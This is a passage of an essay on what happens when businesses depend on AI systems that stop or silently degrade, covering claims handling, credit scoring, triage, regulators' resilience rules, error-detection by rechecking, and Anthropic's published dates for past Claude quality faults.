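A stop that protects the car can still harm other people. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In Austin, a driverless car reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and blocked an ambulance crew. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of North Beach and couldn't move. The collection doesn't count the stops that went well, so it can't show how often stops go wrong.

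The claims desk is the easiest of the three to stop. The agents stop paying or refusing claims, and each claim stays where it was without anyone having to act. Harm still builds up, but usually over hours or days rather than seconds. Much other office work is similar. A law firm's drafting can often wait for weeks, but not on the day before a court deadline.

### Where stopping is unsafe

HSE's guidance separates passive protection, such as cutting off the power, from active protection, such as emergency cooling, which has to keep running to keep the plant safe. Likewise, stopping an AI is safe if the only danger comes from what the AI itself might do, but unsafe if the AI was controlling a danger that continues without it.

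A loss of security monitoring, like a loss of emergency cooling, must be noticed and covered quickly, because intruders keep working when monitoring stops, and disconnecting the systems they might reach also ends the service those systems provide.

Clinical triage, or sorting patients by urgency, can't pause either, because patients keep getting sicker. If a hospital's AI stops sorting and nobody takes over, a patient with a spreading infection may wait behind somebody with a sprained wrist. The hospital needs nurses who can take over triage immediately, even if the rest of the AI's work can wait until the next day.

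A bank that loses its payment screening can't safely pause payments for long, because that would also delay people's wages. An emergency service that loses the AI handling its calls can't safely pause at all.

So the time available weakens the original argument for much office work, but not for these uses. An organisation needs to sort its uses of AI by how long it can do without each, and that time may vary within one department. The insurer, for example, can postpone settling most claims but still has to find the urgent ones promptly.

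### A failure that gives no signal

An organisation with a week to respond can't use that time if it doesn't know anything has gone wrong. A fallback needs a signal to start it, which supports the original argument.

A pressure alarm gives a clear signal because engineers know which pressure is dangerous and a sensor can measure it. Alarms like this can still fail, as one did at the Buncefield oil depot in England, where a faulty sensor kept it from warning operators that a tank was nearly full. An independent switch that should have cut off the flow also failed, and the tank overflowed, leading to an explosion. But engineers could at least have tested both devices against the actual level in the tank.

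Shelby describes a failure that produces no such reading. A lender uses a model to decide who gets credit, then begins to attract a new kind of customer. The model still scores every application on time, and every measure of availability looks normal, but its scores become less and less accurate for the new customers.

Suppose the model gives a group of new applicants a 5 percent chance of failing to repay, when the true figure is 10 percent. The lender might quickly notice that these applicants are, for instance, younger or more often self-employed than earlier ones, but that doesn't show that the scores are wrong. To find that out, the lender has to wait for people to miss payments, which may take a year. It learns even less about applicants it wrongly refused, because they never get the chance to repay.

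Credit decisions eventually turn out to be right or wrong, but nobody may ever learn whether a lawsuit should have settled for less, or whether a burst pipe was really a slow leak. Checking such decisions requires a standard of correctness independent of the model. A second model can supply one only if it makes different mistakes. Otherwise, experienced people have to decide a sample of cases again without seeing the first answer.

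Detecting a rise in errors by rechecking claims takes a lot of staff time. Suppose the insurer's AI agents normally get 2 percent of claims wrong, and the rate rises to 4 percent. Handlers recheck 50 random claims a day, which occupies more than three of the 20 staff. After ten days, they would expect to find about 20 errors in 500 claims instead of the usual 10. That is enough to be fairly confident that the error rate has risen.

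But this assumes that handlers always recognise the right answer. If they normally disagree with the agents on 10 percent of claims because handlers differ among themselves, the same deterioration raises disagreement only to 12 percent. The deterioration is then much harder to distinguish from chance.

| | Handlers always know the right answer | Handlers normally disagree with the agents on 10 percent |
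|---|---|---|
| Claims to recheck for similar confidence | 500 | 2,300 |
| Time needed at 50 a day | 10 days | 46 days |
| Extra wrong decisions in the meantime | 1,200 | about 5,500 |

Each new measurement of the claims desk's accuracy takes a trained person about half an hour, whereas a pressure sensor takes its next reading at almost no cost. But the checking also keeps the handlers who do it in practice, so the insurer gets part of its manual fallback for the same money.

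Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, worry that AI can weaken the means by which people would have caught its errors. The measures they propose include the average time to detection and the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers find. Their paper is a perspective piece and reports no measurements, but the second measure would be easy to collect. If an insurer's reviewers approve most of the planted errors, the fact that they rarely find real ones is weak evidence that real errors are rare.

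### Limits that count only downtime

British regulators require each financial firm to set an *impact tolerance*, a limit on disruption to an important service. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, requires every tolerance to include a length of time, such as 24 hours. Firms must also consider adding other measures, such as the number or value of interrupted transactions.

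Shelby's lender could set a tolerance of 24 hours of downtime and never breach it, because the credit model is never down. A limit on the volume of interrupted transactions would not help either, because the model doesn't interrupt any.

The Financial Conduct Authority's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience* lists loss of data integrity among the factors to consider when setting a tolerance, and tells firms to consider the corruption of critical data in their tests. This doesn't quite cover the lender, whose records may be accurate even when the model draws the wrong conclusion from them.

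Shelby proposes that firms also set tolerances for correctness, defining how wrong a model can be before they treat it as failed. The insurer might decide that an error rate above 4 percent counts as an outage, even if every claim gets an answer within the hour. It would then have to pay for enough rechecking to measure the rate. Shelby concedes that monitoring is much harder when the model belongs to an outside provider, which may change it without notice.

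### What should trigger the switch

The proposal behind the 72-hour test, written for chemical plants, also suggests that people switch the AI off or restrict it to giving advice if it shows signs of malfunction, if the plant approaches a safety limit, or if somebody suspects that something is wrong.

Missing inputs, unfamiliar data and unstable behaviour can be signs that an AI system is failing. In an office, checking for these signs would catch crude faults. If photographs stop loading or the agents suddenly refuse half of all claims, ordinary software can detect the problem and pause the agents. It can also detect a change in customers like the one at Shelby's lender. But a storm changes the mix of claims without making the agents worse. The agents can also get worse while the claims look the same, for instance if builders raise their prices and the agents start to treat honest invoices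 as inflated.

Safety limits are harder to transfer to claims handling, because it has no physical quantity like pressure to measure. The insurer can instead set limits on figures such as the total paid in a day or the share of claims refused. These would catch an agent that pays every claim, but not one that wrongly pays for slow leaks and refuses genuine bursts in roughly equal numbers, because the figures would hardly change.

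Operators at a plant can notice when the AI's advice seems wrong because they can compare it with the gauges in front of them. At the claims desk, few people read the files. Customers who are paid too little may complain, but those who are paid too much probably won't, and some customers whose claims are wrongly refused will assume the insurer is right. Supervisors also need permission to act on a suspicion before they can prove it.

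The insurer can let supervisors stop payments on a suspicion, because a short pause does little harm. In two hours, the 20 staff can recheck about 75 claims. That is enough to detect an error rate of 20 percent, but not a rise from 2 to 4 percent. A pause would do more harm in a hospital or a security team, so they need something ready to take over before they act on a suspicion.

Switching back to the agents also needs a rule. HSE advises that a plant's automatic shutdowns should not normally reset themselves. By the same reasoning, the agents shouldn't regain the power to pay claims just because the daily totals look normal again. Before restoring that power, staff could compare the agents' suggestions with their own decisions on a sample of claims.

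### The decisions already made

If the agents stop visibly, the insurer knows which claims are waiting, but after ten days of unnoticed errors it has 60,000 decided claims and doesn't know which are wrong. About 2,400 of them are. If each of its 20 handlers can recheck 15 claims a day, rechecking all 60,000 would take 200 working days. The handlers would have to do this on top of the backlog of new claims, at a time when the insurer has least reason to trust its AI to help.

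The insurer could first review the decisions where an error would do the most harm, starting with refusals. If the agents refused 5 percent of claims, the whole staff would need ten days to recheck the 3,000 refusals. Ordinary software could pick out the largest payments for the next round.

Whether AI can help depends on what went wrong. If the provider changed the model and the earlier version is still available, the insurer could run the old claims through that version and recheck only those that come out differently. If the customers or prices changed, the earlier version would probably make the same mistakes. Another company's model might avoid them, but handlers would have to test it on a sample before relying on it.

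Some wrong decisions can't be put right. A person the lender wrongly refused may have lost the house they wanted to buy, and a fraudster is unlikely to return the money. The PRA accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for instance when a firm can't be sure of the data behind it. The FCA similarly says that resuming a degraded service is usually appropriate only if the benefits outweigh the harm of keeping it closed until it is fully repaired. A firm that follows this advice will sometimes stop a service safely rather than run it in a degraded mode, but it has to know about the fault first.

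### How long real failures have lasted

Measurements of how long faults take to detect would show how serious this problem is. Few organisations publish them, but Anthropic has given dates for several faults that made Claude's answers worse while the service kept running. The 2025 dates below come from its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), and the 2026 dates come from its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

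| Fault | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug affecting some answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Separate bug affecting some answers from Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 | August 26, 2025 | September 5 | 10 |
| Lower default for how much Claude Code reasons | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Bug that repeatedly discarded Claude's earlier reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
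| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

These periods include diagnosis and repair, so they are longer than the time to detection. Anthropic chose the lower default in March 2026 to make the tool faster and told users about it, so it wasn't a hidden fault. Users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Still, the middle figure is 15 days, while the visible outages of September 2026 lasted a few hours. In 15 days, the insurer's agents would decide 90,000 claims.

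The 2025 faults were hard to find partly because they affected only some requests. In the worst hour, on August 31, a routing error affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The Decoder reported that internal checks did not catch the problems right away and that they came to light only after numerous user complaints. Anthropic opened an incident in early September, about four weeks after the first bug appeared.

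Much the same happened in 2026, when Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't easily tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Neither staff use nor its tests initially reproduced the faults. The bug that discarded reasoning had passed several human and automated code reviews. Anthropic had spent weeks testing the instruction to keep answers short, but only a broader set of tests revealed a 3 percent drop in quality on one test.

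An ordinary organisation would probably take longer. Anthropic has specialists who measure its models, and many of its users are programmers who read the answers and run the code. InfoQ (2026) quotes a user who pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious to someone working with the model directly, but goes unnoticed in an automated pipeline until several tasks later. The insurer's agents are much more like an automated pipeline.

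Better AI may shorten the delay in noticing a fault. When Anthropic later gave two of its models the code containing the bug and enough of the surrounding software, the newer Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Better AI helps more with faults in code than with a model whose customers have changed.

One company's faults can't establish how long silent degradation usually lasts, and nobody appears to have published comparable dates for an organisation that had delegated claims or credit decisions. The insurer could measure its own delay with a drill. It could have a weaker model decide a small share of claims without telling the supervisors, and count the days until somebody noticed. A separate team would correct the errors before customers heard anything. If noticing took two days and the affected claims could wait a week, the insurer would have time to bring in its fallback. If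 noticing took a month, a real fault would leave even a fully staffed claims department with tens of thousands of doubtful decisions already made.
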